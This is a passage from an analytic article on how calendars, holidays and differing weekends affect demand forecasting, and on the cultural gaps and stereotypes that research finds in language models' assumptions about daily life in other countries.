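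The holiday term gives a holiday the same effect every time, so it cannot represent how Ramadan's effect changes as the month moves from summer to winter. It also treats holidays as independent and adds their effects to those of the ordinary week. Suppose that 80% of employees are at work on a normal weekday and 10% at the weekend, and that a festival on a weekday lowers the figure by 70 percentage points. If the festival falls at the weekend, the formula predicts that −60% will be at work. Prophet can multiply effects instead of adding them, which avoids impossible values, but it would still count the same day off twice.

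Ramadan is also harder to model because people change when they do things as well as how much they do. Suppose hourly electricity demand is 10 units lower than usual for 12 hours of the day and 10 units higher for the other 12. The best single value of k is zero, so the model would show no effect and be wrong by 10 units every hour. It needs a separate Ramadan effect for each hour, or better, for each hour before and after sunset, because the time of the evening meal changes with the season and latitude. The food surveys can't be used to estimate these hourly effects because they provide only one figure a day.

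### What a holiday calendar is worth

*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a local calendar improves the forecasts of four recent general models. The models forecast one day at a time for a year on nine hourly series, including traffic in Madrid, public transport in New York, electricity in Germany and water use in Alicante.

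The researchers supplied the same calendar in seven forms. One gives the hour and weekday as sines and cosines, plus a holiday flag. Another treats every public holiday as a Sunday and supplies the average past value for each hour on such days. A third does the same but treats holidays as an eighth day of the week. The table gives the average error, scaled so that 1 equals the usual error from repeating the value from a week earlier.

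| Model | Holidays, no calendar | Holidays, flag | Holidays, as Sunday | Holidays, as eighth day | Other days, no calendar | Other days, as eighth day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

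Without a calendar, the models' errors were about three to four times as large on holidays as on other days. The better encodings cut the holiday error roughly in half. This barely changes the overall score, because holidays make up only about 3% of the year. For TimesFM-3, treating holidays as Sundays cut the holiday error by 53% but the error over all days by only 4%.

Treating a holiday as a Sunday gave three of the four models their lowest holiday error, but all the data come from Spain, Germany and the United States, where Sunday is a day of rest. In a country where people work on Sundays, the same encoding would make the model predict an ordinary working day on every public holiday. The eighth-day encoding does nearly as well and doesn't depend on Sunday being a day of rest. A developer who chose between them by their scores on these nine series would probably still pick the Sunday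 encoding.

Even the eighth-day encoding puts all holidays in one category. The models' input also covered only the previous 8,192 hours, or 341 days, so a forecast for Christmas could not use data from the Christmas before. The models had to estimate each festival from other kinds of holiday. On the first day of Ramadan, an input of that length would include only about the last 17 days of the previous Ramadan.

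A good calendar can improve forecasts for ordinary days too. Ziel, cited by Kreusel and colleagues, compared 31 ways to represent holidays in German electricity data and found that modelling holidays cut forecast error by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on other days. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows a likely reason. After demand fell on the 1 May holiday, a holiday input helped the model predict that it would rise again the next working day.

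An automated repair can still rely on one country's holidays. In *TimeRSI* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 predicted 195 orders for a customer on 4 July 2024, but the true number was zero. An AI agent then wrote a rule for 4 July, Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year's Day. The rule sets the forecast to zero if there are at least four past holiday observations and at least 80% of them were zero. It worked for all 144 values on those dates. Because the rule requires evidence from past sales, it would probably do little harm in Egypt, but it would never check Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends Ramadan.

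### Spring Festival

China's Spring Festival, or Lunar New Year, starts on a different date each year between late January and late February. *Highly-Accurate Electricity Load Estimation via Knowledge Aggregation* (2022) lists it with earthquakes and severe weather among the "chance factors" behind irregular changes in monthly electricity demand. Unlike an earthquake, the festival has a date that is known decades ahead, and it appears irregular only because Gregorian months don't follow the moon.

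In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of forecasting daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. They all work for the travel company Trip.com. The forecasts started on 1 February 2026 and covered the official holiday from 15 to 23 February.

| Method | Average error in the holiday (tickets a day) | Average percentage error in the holiday |
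|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, past sales only | 857 | 263% |
| Prophet, with holiday dates | 507 | 156% |
| Language-model agent correcting TimesFM | 102 | 33% |

TimesFM predicted that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level, but they fell sharply. Prophet had the holiday dates and predicted a fall, but its reduction was too small and much the same throughout. The agent looked up sales around the same lunar dates in earlier years, then made one correction for the run-up to the festival and another for the holiday itself. Someone who knew only that millions of Chinese people travel for Spring Festival might have raised the forecast for this route instead of lowering it.

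The test covers one route and one festival, and the data included only two earlier Spring Festivals. It also doesn't compare the language-model agent with a short program that copies the previous year's sales pattern and shifts it to the new lunar date. If that program did as well, the improvement would come from using the right calendar and not from the agent's reasoning.

The festival also affects behaviour for longer than the official dates suggest. Nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic and industry, is an indirect measure of activity. *Ground-Level NO2 Surveillance from Space Across China for High Resolution* reports that levels fell around the 2019 festival as factories gradually closed, and returned to normal only after the Lantern Festival on 19 February. The whole cycle lasted about four weeks, although the official holiday lasted one. Flagging only the official week would therefore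 miss most of the period of unusual activity.

### Fridays and the Emirates' change of weekend

NO2 levels dip on different days in places with different weekends. *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities* found that Friday levels in Baghdad, Erbil and Mosul were 18% to 19% below the weekly average in recent satellite data, compared with 4% to 9% in an older, longer record. The researchers attribute the change mainly to rising emissions, which make the human contribution stand out more from the natural background. The larger weekly effect is therefore poor evidence that Iraqis changed their Friday habits.

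A weekend can also be partial. *A Multi-Year Aerosol Characterization for the Greater Tehran Area* found clearer air in Tehran on Fridays, the usual day off, and to some extent on Thursdays, when some industries work shorter hours. A yes-or-no weekend flag would misclassify Thursday for part of the workforce. Developers also can't infer the weekend from a country's main religion, since Turkey and Morocco are mostly Muslim and rest on Saturday and Sunday.

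The United Arab Emirates provides something close to a natural experiment, because its weekend changed while its people, roads and climate stayed the same. The official weekend was Friday until 1999, Thursday and Friday until 2006, and then Friday and Saturday, according to a history in the Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper. On 1 January 2022 the government moved it to Saturday and Sunday, with a half-day's work on Friday. From that day, a model trained on Emirati data from 2021 would no longer have matched the country's working week.

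The change was not uniform. Most private firms followed the government, the Khaleej Times later reported, but the emirate of Sharjah gave its public employees Friday, Saturday and Sunday off. Some companies that trade mainly with neighbouring countries planned to keep the old weekend, according to SHRM (2022), an association for human resources professionals. Any single national entry for Friday in a calendar table would be wrong for some of these workers.

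The effect would be hard to measure from the first weeks alone. The National's *UAE residents wake to first Friday of the new working week* (2022) describes quiet roads on the first working Friday, but Covid-19 cases were rising and many people were working or studying from home. A better test would compare traffic or electricity demand on Fridays and Sundays over the years before and after the change. Researchers could use the other Gulf states as a control, because Friday remained a day off there (World Economic Forum, *United Arab Emirates to change its weekend*, 2021). If Friday's share of weekly traffic rose in Dubai but not in Kuwait City, the new weekend would be a more likely cause than the end of the pandemic.

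### Language models and other calendars

A language model may have to work out a festival's date before it can predict what people will do. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested models with 37,380 questions that required converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Islamic, Hebrew, Persian, Chinese lunar or Indian Shaka calendar. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 34.5% accuracy. They did worse on future dates than on past ones, and worse when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 59.3%.

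These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and even then the problem was easy to fix. When the researchers let GPT-4o write code that called a calendar converter, its accuracy rose to 95.3%. But the same converter had produced the answer key, so the result shows that the model could use the tool but doesn't show whether the converter's dates matched the days people observed.

That difference matters for Islamic festivals, because some authorities begin a month only when someone sights the new moon. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a system that answers questions about Islam, converts dates by fixed rules but warns users that the actual date may differ by a day between regions. If a three-day holiday starts a day later than the table states, a forecast that uses the table will be wrong on the day before the holiday begins and on its last day.

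### Where a table of dates is enough

Forecasters of European electricity demand commonly assume that a table of dates is enough to account for holidays. *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) treats all calendar effects as known in advance and national in scope. This is reasonable for a holiday such as 1 May in Germany, when most workplaces must close by law on a fixed date, and the paper's results show how well a table can work in such cases. It is less reasonable when the date depends on a sighting of the moon, when regions set their own rules or when only part of the population takes part.

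Partial observance changes the size of the effect as well as its timing. Suppose that fasting halves lunchtime restaurant visits among those who fast and doesn't change anyone else's. Visits would then fall by 45% in a city where 90% of customers fast, and by 10% in a city where 20% do. A model whose Ramadan flag was trained in the first city would predict a fall in the second that is 4.5 times the actual one, even if it had the right dates for both. A developer would need to multiply the flag by an estimate of the local share of people who fast, which may differ between districts of the same city.

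Another option is to measure what people are doing. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, used mobile-network data to build an index of how many people were at work in France. During the energy crisis of winter 2022–23, French electricity demand was 10.6% lower than temperature and the time of year would predict. Adding the phone data to the best forecast cut its typical error from 1.4 to 1.16 gigawatts. The index had the same relationship with demand on holidays as on ordinary days, so it removed much of the need to treat holidays separately, as the rest-day input did in the invented example of two countries with different weekends.

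Such an index could detect a Thursday half-day in Tehran or a Dubai firm that kept its old weekend, provided that phone ownership was similar across the groups concerned. But it describes only past days, so it can't be used on the eve of a festival to predict that most people will stay at home the next day. A forecaster could take the festival's date from the calendar and use phone data from its previous occurrence to estimate how many people will observe it.

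## What language models believe about everyday life in other countries

A forecaster who knows the date of a festival still has to find out what people do on it. A language model can answer quickly because it has trained on text about almost every country. It will describe when people in Addis Ababa eat dinner or how a family in Lima spends New Year. Each description is a prediction about behaviour, and wrong descriptions are as fluent as correct ones.

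### Ignorance, default and stereotype

Suppose a user in Dhaka asks a model to plan a weekend family outing, and it suggests Sunday, when Bangladeshi schools are open. The model may never have learned that the weekend there is Friday and Saturday, or it may have learned this but assumed a Western weekend because the user didn't mention Bangladesh. If the user does mention it, the model may still go wrong by filling all of Friday with prayer and a traditional meal when the family would rather watch cricket.

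Let p(y | c) be the share of people in country c for whom answer y is right. Let q(y | c) be the chance that the model gives y when the prompt names c, and q(y) the chance that it gives y when the prompt names no country.

- Ignorance: q(y | c) is far from p(y | c) because the model has learned too little about c.
- Wrong default: q(y) follows the habits of some other country, even if q(y | c) is accurate.
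- Stereotype: q(y | c) favours answers that are distinctive of c over answers that are common there.

In an invented example, 60% of people in a country ate rice and vegetables last night and 5% ate the national dish. In other countries, 40% ate rice and vegetables and 0.1% ate that dish. The dish is therefore 50 times as common in the country as elsewhere, while rice and vegetables are only 1.5 times as common. A model that usually names the national dish when asked what people there had for dinner has learned what distinguishes the country from others, which is a poor guide to what people there eat.

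Developers can tell a gap in a model's knowledge from a wrong default by asking the same question with and without the country's name. To detect a stereotype, they need many answers and a survey to compare them with, because a single stereotyped answer may be true of someone.

### BLEnD: five hundred questions in sixteen places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on facts that people rarely write down, such as what young children eat as a snack. People from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates. They inserted each country's name into every template and translated the questions into 13 languages. Five local people then answered each question, with up to three short answers per person.

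The researchers counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any answer the local people had written, and excluded questions that three or more of those people could not answer. When asked in the local languages, 16 models averaged 79.2% for the United States, 69.1% for Spain, 50.8% for Iran, 41.9% for North Korea, 21.2% for northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best model at the time, had a gap of 57 percentage points between its highest and lowest scores across places.

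Some of this gap comes from the test. On average, only 3.2 of the five local people gave the most popular answer to a question, so a sixth might well have given an answer that wasn't on the list. Matching a model's answer to the list is also harder in languages whose words take many forms. If the local people wrote that dinner is at 19:00 or 20:00, the test marks 19:30 wrong, just as it does midnight, so the scores don't measure how far off a model's mealtimes are.

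Models did better on work and education than on food and holidays. Myung and colleagues suggest this is because food and leisure are more subjective. Another possible reason is that office hours and school subjects vary less between countries, so a model can often be right about Ethiopia by giving the American answer.

### What newer models score

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to 33 combinations of language and culture and invited other teams to compete on it. They also tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It scored 80.2% on the original questions for the United States, 35.4% on those for Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% on those for northern Nigeria in Hausa. The gap was still large, although Ethiopia's score was well above the 2024 average.

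The original questions may no longer be a fair test, because their answers have been public since 2024. The winning system in the short-answer contest scored 100% on China and 97.8% on Ethiopia, and its scores in English and in the local language were the same or nearly the same for every country. It averaged 59.5% on the newly written answer sets. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some recent models had trained on the published answers. This system also looked up information in a database before answering, so it could have found the answers there instead.

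GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt and no database, also averaged 59.5% on the new sets. Its scores in English ranged from 85.2% for Singapore to 43.4% for Morocco, with France at 67.4% and Ireland at 60.0%. The model does not always score highest on Western countries, though its scores also depend on how much the local people agreed with one another.

In a multiple-choice version, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% and the best team 94.8%. The wrong options are answers from other countries, so these scores show that models can usually pick out the local answer when they see it. For Morocco, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 84.9% of the time, about twice its short-answer score. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, because Myung and colleagues dropped questions without a typical answer when they built the original multiple-choice set. Someone who asks a model to plan a day in Rabat doesn't supply four options,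 so the short-answer score is closer to what that person would experience.

### What wrong answers look like

Myung and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's wrong answers by hand. About 48% of those for Ethiopia were stereotypical, mostly concerning food or festivals. The model repeatedly answered food questions about West Java, in Indonesia, with seblak, a well-known local dish. It often gave South Korean answers for North Korea, and answers from other Caucasus countries for Azerbaijan. It also invented a famous Azerbaijani basketball player.

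A shortage of training text probably contributed to all of these errors. When a model is trained on little text about a place, most of that text covers what visitors and encyclopedias single out, and the model can fill the remaining gaps with facts about a neighbouring place. Training on more text about daily life in West Java should help with both problems.

A model can stereotype even a country it knows well. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for short texts about people eating, reading, dressing or travelling, and generated 500 texts for each prompt. When the prompt asked in English for an American reading a favourite book, 499 of one model's 500 texts named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Each text is plausible on its own, but together they suggest that nearly all Americans have the same favourite book.

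### When the prompt names no country

BLEnD's questions always name the country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) calls this a crutch, because a model that answers correctly when the country is named may give an answer that fits a different country when it isn't. Users often leave the name out, since they know where they are.

The MAKIEVAL prompts came in three forms. One named the country, another gave only a typical first name, such as Juan, and a neutral one gave neither. With neutral prompts, Meta's Llama 3 often named items from a country where the prompt's language is spoken. Turkish prompts produced Turkish items and Japanese prompts produced Japanese ones, along with some from Italy, China and the United States. A first name had a weaker effect than the name of the country.

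In neutral English texts, Llama 3 mentioned Italian items ten times as often as American ones. The researchers classified items by country of origin, which can differ from where people use them. Americans eat pasta too, so this result doesn't mean that the model assumed its characters were Italian.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, looked for a default in descriptions of streets. They showed 3,000 street photographs from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described every photograph once with a neutral prompt and once in each of seven regional cultural contexts. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors e, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far each regional version lay from the neutral one:

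d = 1 − cos(e_neutral, e_region)

The average distance was 0.134 for Europe and Northern America and 0.174 for the other regions. In a second task, the models scored the streets from 0 to 100 for qualities such as safety, wealth and beauty. The European and North American context again changed the scores least, and the sub-Saharan African context changed them most.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' neutral view is culturally closer to Europe and North America. The result is consistent across models and tasks, but the study compares each model's neutral answers only with the same model's answers when told to take a regional view. A large difference between the neutral and African answers could mean that the model wrongly defaults to a Western view, or that it exaggerates the African view into a stereotype. Only descriptions by people from each region could distinguish these explanations.

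The researchers had such descriptions for one region, from volunteers who photograph places across Britain and Ireland. Telling the models to take a British view reduced the distance between their texts and the volunteers' by only 0.005 to 0.016, from about 0.52. The volunteers' texts were far more varied and less cheerful than the models'. In a separate comparison, the researchers used pairs of streets that people of different ages, sexes or countries had ranked differently. In 81.7% of cases, the model gave the same ranking whichever group it was meant to represent.

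### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) against World Values Survey answers from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. The researchers turned each person's answers on 46 subjects, including income, health, religion and trust in government, into a short profile. Each model then used the profile to predict how satisfied the person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10.

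For comparison, the researchers fitted two standard regressions to 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. The regressions were wrong by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 to 1.80. The difference of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or marrying.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that the regressions had an advantage. The regressions were trained on the actual satisfaction scores of about 51,000 people, including people in every country tested, while the language models were given none. The comparison therefore shows how much a survey helps prediction where one exists. A government without a survey would need to know whether a language model predicts satisfaction better than a regression fitted to other countries. The leave-one-country-out test from the phone studies would show this.

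Errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Part of this is unavoidable, because any method designed to keep the average error small will avoid extreme guesses. The regressions showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

The models also understated differences between countries, even though each profile named the country. Adjusted for income, health and other personal circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models predicted average or below-average satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where people are unusually satisfied. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) likewise reports that models understate the spread of well-being, though they largely preserve how it varies with social and economic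 position.

The problem is clearest with income. Extra income is associated with a larger rise in satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same rise in both. A difference between populations in how two variables are related is called concept shift.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the errors partly to training text that comes mostly from rich, well-connected countries. Errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, and three of the four models did worst in Ethiopia. The fourth, Gemma, did best in Iraq and worst in Mexico. A model that predicts much the same thing for everyone will do best where the local average is close to its prediction, regardless of how much text about the country it was trained on.

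The other reason is that models rely on associations between words. They overrated education, which people often write about as a route to a good life, and underrated a person's sense of freedom. The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested this by giving the models fake research papers on absurd habits. One set of papers linked hearing unicorn voices to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. The models then predicted the satisfaction of people with habits in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. Predictions from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually between the two extremes and reversed when the papers' findings were reversed, while Claude's barely changed.

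This shows that three of the models extend a finding to anything that sounds similar, but not that they made their errors about Ethiopia in the same way. A person who knew nothing else about creatures that speak riddles might also guess by resemblance, whereas researchers have plenty of evidence about education.

### Synthetic respondents in the Gulf

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for survey respondents in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. In psychology, "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. On average, GPT-4's answers were reasonably similar to human answers in all three countries, but they tended to correlate less strongly with human answers in the two Gulf states.

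GPT-4's simulated respondents were also more progressive and more financially literate than real people. Surprisingly, this bias was smaller in the Gulf. The two results are compatible, because a model can get the overall level of support about right while misjudging which proposals people prefer. A ministry choosing between policies would care more about errors in that ranking, which a low average bias would hide.

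### What an hour of waiting is worth

In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told five models to act as a user's personal assistant. The user has arrived for an appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get a partial refund for waiting an hour. The only personal detail in the prompt is the user's country. The assistant must accept or decline the offer, so its assumptions about that country could cost the user money.

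The researchers repeated this for 193 countries with 49 refunds, from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers for each country:

P(accept | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × r)))

Here r is the refund, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The curve crosses 50% at r = −a / b, which is the model's switching point. If a = −8 and b = 2, for example, the model starts to accept at $4. He and colleagues set values below $1 to $1 and values above $25 to $25.

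The table gives switching points averaged over three wordings of the prompt. The last two columns give the share of the variation between countries (R²) that mean income and patience scores each explain.

| Model | Africa | South America | Europe | R², income | R², patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $16.8 | $20.7 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $3.0 | $6.6 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
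| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $1.6 | $6.3 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $6.5 | $8.8 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $15.4 | $18.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Average | $7.5 | $8.7 | $12.2 | | |

All five models assign the highest price to Europeans' time, and all but Mistral assign the lowest to Africans'. The average is $12.2 for Europe and $7.5 for Africa, but the models differ widely. The European price is almost six times the African price for GLM, but only 12% higher for Mistral.

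For some models, the prompt's wording affected prices as much as geography did. Mistral's average for each continent was between $9 and $18 with two of the prompts, but with the third, its price for all 193 countries was at the $25 cap, meaning $25 or more. In a pilot test, its price for Afghanistan also ranged from $12.3 to over $25, depending on how many refund amounts the researchers tried and how they spaced them. DeepSeek's and GLM's prices were much more stable and followed income most closely.

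The weak link with patience is less informative than it seems because the patience scores come from people's choices between money now and more money later, not from their willingness to sit in a waiting room for an hour. He and colleagues also say that none of their indicators is the right answer. Nobody has asked people in 193 countries what refund they would accept, so the study can show that models treat countries differently but not which prices are wrong.

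Economists often value time by earnings, so a model that puts a lower price on users' time in a poorer country is not necessarily stereotyping. If the prompt gives only the country, the lower price may reflect a reasonable guess about the user's income. That guess would be unfair to a well-paid surgeon in Nairobi, whose AI assistant might make her wait to save $2. Researchers could test for stereotyping by adding the user's salary to the prompt. If the country still changed the price as much as before, the model would be relying on the user's country despite having better evidence of income.

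### Larger models, local languages and retrieval

The well-being study used small or mid-sized models that are now old, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably have better information about Ethiopian meals, but that alone can't correct a wrong default about where a user lives. Training data doesn't reveal an unidentified user's location, so it has to be supplied or requested.

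Making a model larger may not remove its stereotypes. In the MAKIEVAL texts, the small Llama 3 model mentioned the most different items, an average of 37 per set of texts, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3 mentioned the fewest, an average of 15. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes what a model has learned about a population from how it answers. A model may have learned that a country's readers like hundreds of books and still name the same one every time.

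Asking in the local language helps in some places and does harm in others. The table gives GPT-4.1's short-answer scores from Ousidhoum and colleagues.

| Country | Local language | Score, local language | Score, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
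| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

Asking in the local language raises the score where the model handles that language well. Some of the low scores probably reflect how the answers were marked. When one team had people recheck its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Morocco trails Egypt by 33 points in Arabic but by only 15 in English, so the language, or how answers in it were marked, accounts for more than half of the gap in Arabic. These factors explain much less of Ethiopia's gap with the United States. On the original questions, switching from Amharic to English raised GPT-4.1's score by only 7 points, which left Ethiopia 38 points behind.

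Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before answering, is the most direct way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. The winning short-answer system combined retrieval with GPT-5.2 but on average scored no higher than the older GPT-4.1. It scored 17 points higher on Ecuador in Spanish and 14 points lower on Singapore in Tamil. Another team found that retrieval helped with Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered scores for Britain and the United States, where the model could already answer correctly and the documents could introduce errors.

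Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried the simplest form of this remedy by telling Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is typically lower than in most other regions. Claude's errors for those countries fell substantially, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, even though the added sentence did not mention that region. Developers who correct a model for one region therefore have to retest it in the others.

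A sentence about an average also doesn't show the model how people differ. A time-use survey does, because it records how many people eat at seven, eight or ten. A model with that data could still tell every user that dinner is at eight. That would be a sensible answer to one question but a poor basis for simulating a whole city's evening.

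## Language-model agents that stand in for residents

Some researchers now use language models to simulate a city's residents one at a time and then add up the results. A transport planner could use such a simulation to estimate how many people will drive into the centre at eight in the morning, or how many will be at home during a heatwave. Planners usually rely on household travel surveys for this, but surveys are expensive and infrequent. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues, 2025) suggests that simulated diaries may be useful where detailed local surveys are limited or missing. Errors are also hardest to find in these places, because checking the diaries would require the survey data they lack.

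### From a profile to a traffic forecast

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *GenWorld*, simulate Higashihiroshima, a Japanese city of about 200,000 people. Their system works in five steps:

1. A program creates 196,608 artificial residents whose ages, households and occupations match census figures for each small area.
2. A prompt gives a language model a resident's age group, occupation and type of day. The model rates six outlines of a day from 0 to 10, such as home, work, leisure and home again. It also rates the activities that could fill each part.
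3. The program draws an outline and activities at random, favouring those with higher ratings. It takes start times and durations from Japan's national time-use survey, which gives a complete schedule.
4. It assigns each resident a home and, where needed, a school or workplace, then picks suitable places for the other activities.
5. It adds up the schedules to show how many people are in each district at each hour and how many trips use each road.

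Asking the model to choose every resident's next move every 15 minutes would take about 19 million calls per simulated day. Li and colleagues therefore collect the ratings in advance, asking the model ten times for each combination of age group, occupation and day type. *CityBehavEx* (2026) reduces calls by having a language model write a pool of day-long diaries, which a smaller model matches to groups of similar residents.

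Turning ratings into probabilities also introduces an error. The program divides each outline's average rating by the total for all six. If the five less popular outlines get at least 1 point each, the favourite's probability can't exceed 10 / 15, or 67%. In a city where 90% of office workers have the same kind of weekday, the simulation would be too varied even if the model ranked the outlines perfectly.

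Golrokh Amin and colleagues rely more on the language model, which generates each trip's start and end times, purpose, mode of transport and distance. When a simulation uses less local data, its results depend more on the model's assumptions about people.

### What a model assumes about a neighbourhood

In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions without simulating individuals. They used location records from 976,652 phones in the Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco areas to calculate eight measures of movement for 8,756 neighbourhoods. The measures include how widely a resident's usual places are spread and how varied their routes are. For each measure, the researchers divided each city's neighbourhoods into low, middle and high thirds. They then gave a language model the city's name and a description of one neighbourhood,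 including its income, ethnic mix, car ownership and access to public transport, and asked it to predict which third the neighbourhood belonged to.

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best language model for each city and measure averaged 0.435, while the best conventional model trained on local neighbourhoods averaged 0.580. The language models therefore improved on guessing by about 41% as much as the conventional models did. On the spread of usual places, the language models scored 0.484, compared with 0.670 for the conventional models. On the variety of routes, the language models scored 0.342, close to chance.

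Abrar and colleagues point out that the gap is unsurprising, because the conventional models had trained on the actual outcomes. A conventional model trained on other places would be a fairer comparison, as with the predictions of life satisfaction. The thirds are also relative to each city, so a language model could score high without correctly estimating how much people there travel, which planners also need to know.

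A model can also predict the right third for the wrong reason. To check for this, the researchers introduced a test called directional alignment, which compares the model's stated reasons with the data. For each city and measure, a regression first shows whether a feature, such as income, goes with more movement (+1) or less (−1) when the other features stay the same. The language model then states, for each neighbourhood, whether that feature pushes movement up (+1), down (−1) or neither way (0). The researchers multiply the two:

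agreement = direction in the data × direction given by the model

They sort the neighbourhoods into five groups, from least to most of the feature, and test whether agreement rises or falls across the groups. For example, if areas with more elderly residents have less movement, the direction in the data is −1. If the model answers "up" where few residents are elderly and "down" where many are, agreement rises from −1 to +1, and the model is aligned. Agreement falls if the answers are reversed.

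The researchers applied this to Google's Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate model overall, for seven measures in four cities. For nine of the ten features, the direction of the effect was the same in every clear case, regardless of city or measure. A larger share of Black residents lowered movement and a higher income raised it in all 25 clear cases for each. A larger share of Asian residents also raised movement in all 25 clear cases, but the regressions gave the opposite direction in 27 of 28 cases.

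For Asian residents, the data vary almost as little as the model's answers, so the model's error is in the direction, not the lack of variation. Some of the disagreement may also come from the method, because the regression holds income constant while the model may be describing the simple association. If areas with more Asian residents were richer, and richer people travelled further, both directions could be correct. The researchers also collected the directions with a separate prompt, so the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its predictions. A more direct test would change one feature in the original prompt and record whether the prediction changed.

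Assuming that a trait is always linked to behaviour in the same direction is likely to cause more errors between countries. Higher income may go with longer trips where wealthy people live in distant suburbs, and with shorter trips where they live in the centre. A model that always links higher income to more movement would be wrong in the second case. This change in the relationship between income and travel is a concept shift, and it is hard to observe in only four American cities.

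### Time budgets and stereotypes

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, compared how people and language models divide up a whole day. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 the profiles of 4,307 participants in the American Time Use Survey. Each model divided 1,440 minutes between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. The researchers then fitted the same decision model to the real and the generated days. It assumes that a person chooses the minutes h for each activity j to maximise

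U = Σ w_j × ln(h_j), with Σ h_j = 1,440

The weights w depend on characteristics such as age, income and race. The best choice gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the total weight. Someone with weights of 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 5 for sleep and 3 for everything else would spend 240, 240, 600 and 360 minutes on them. The researchers can compare the weights to see which characteristics have a different effect in a model than in the survey, even when the average day looks right.

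One detail of the published method can't be correct as written, because the researchers set the weight for "everything else" to zero as a reference point, which under this formula would leave no time for those activities. They presumably fitted a variant of the formula, such as one using exponentials.

Among groups large enough to judge, the biggest mismatches were for Black people and married people. The table shows how being Black rather than White changes the weight of each activity relative to "everything else".

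| Activity | Survey | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.075 | −0.008 | 0.163 | 0.002 |
| Leisure | 0.164 | −0.053 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Sleep and personal care | 0.189 | 0.040 | 0.001 | −0.039 | 0.019 | −0.039 |

The survey figures for work and leisure have margins of error of about 0.10. An ordinary regression on the same data shows no clear difference between Black and White participants in either activity, so the size of the mismatch depends partly on the decision model.

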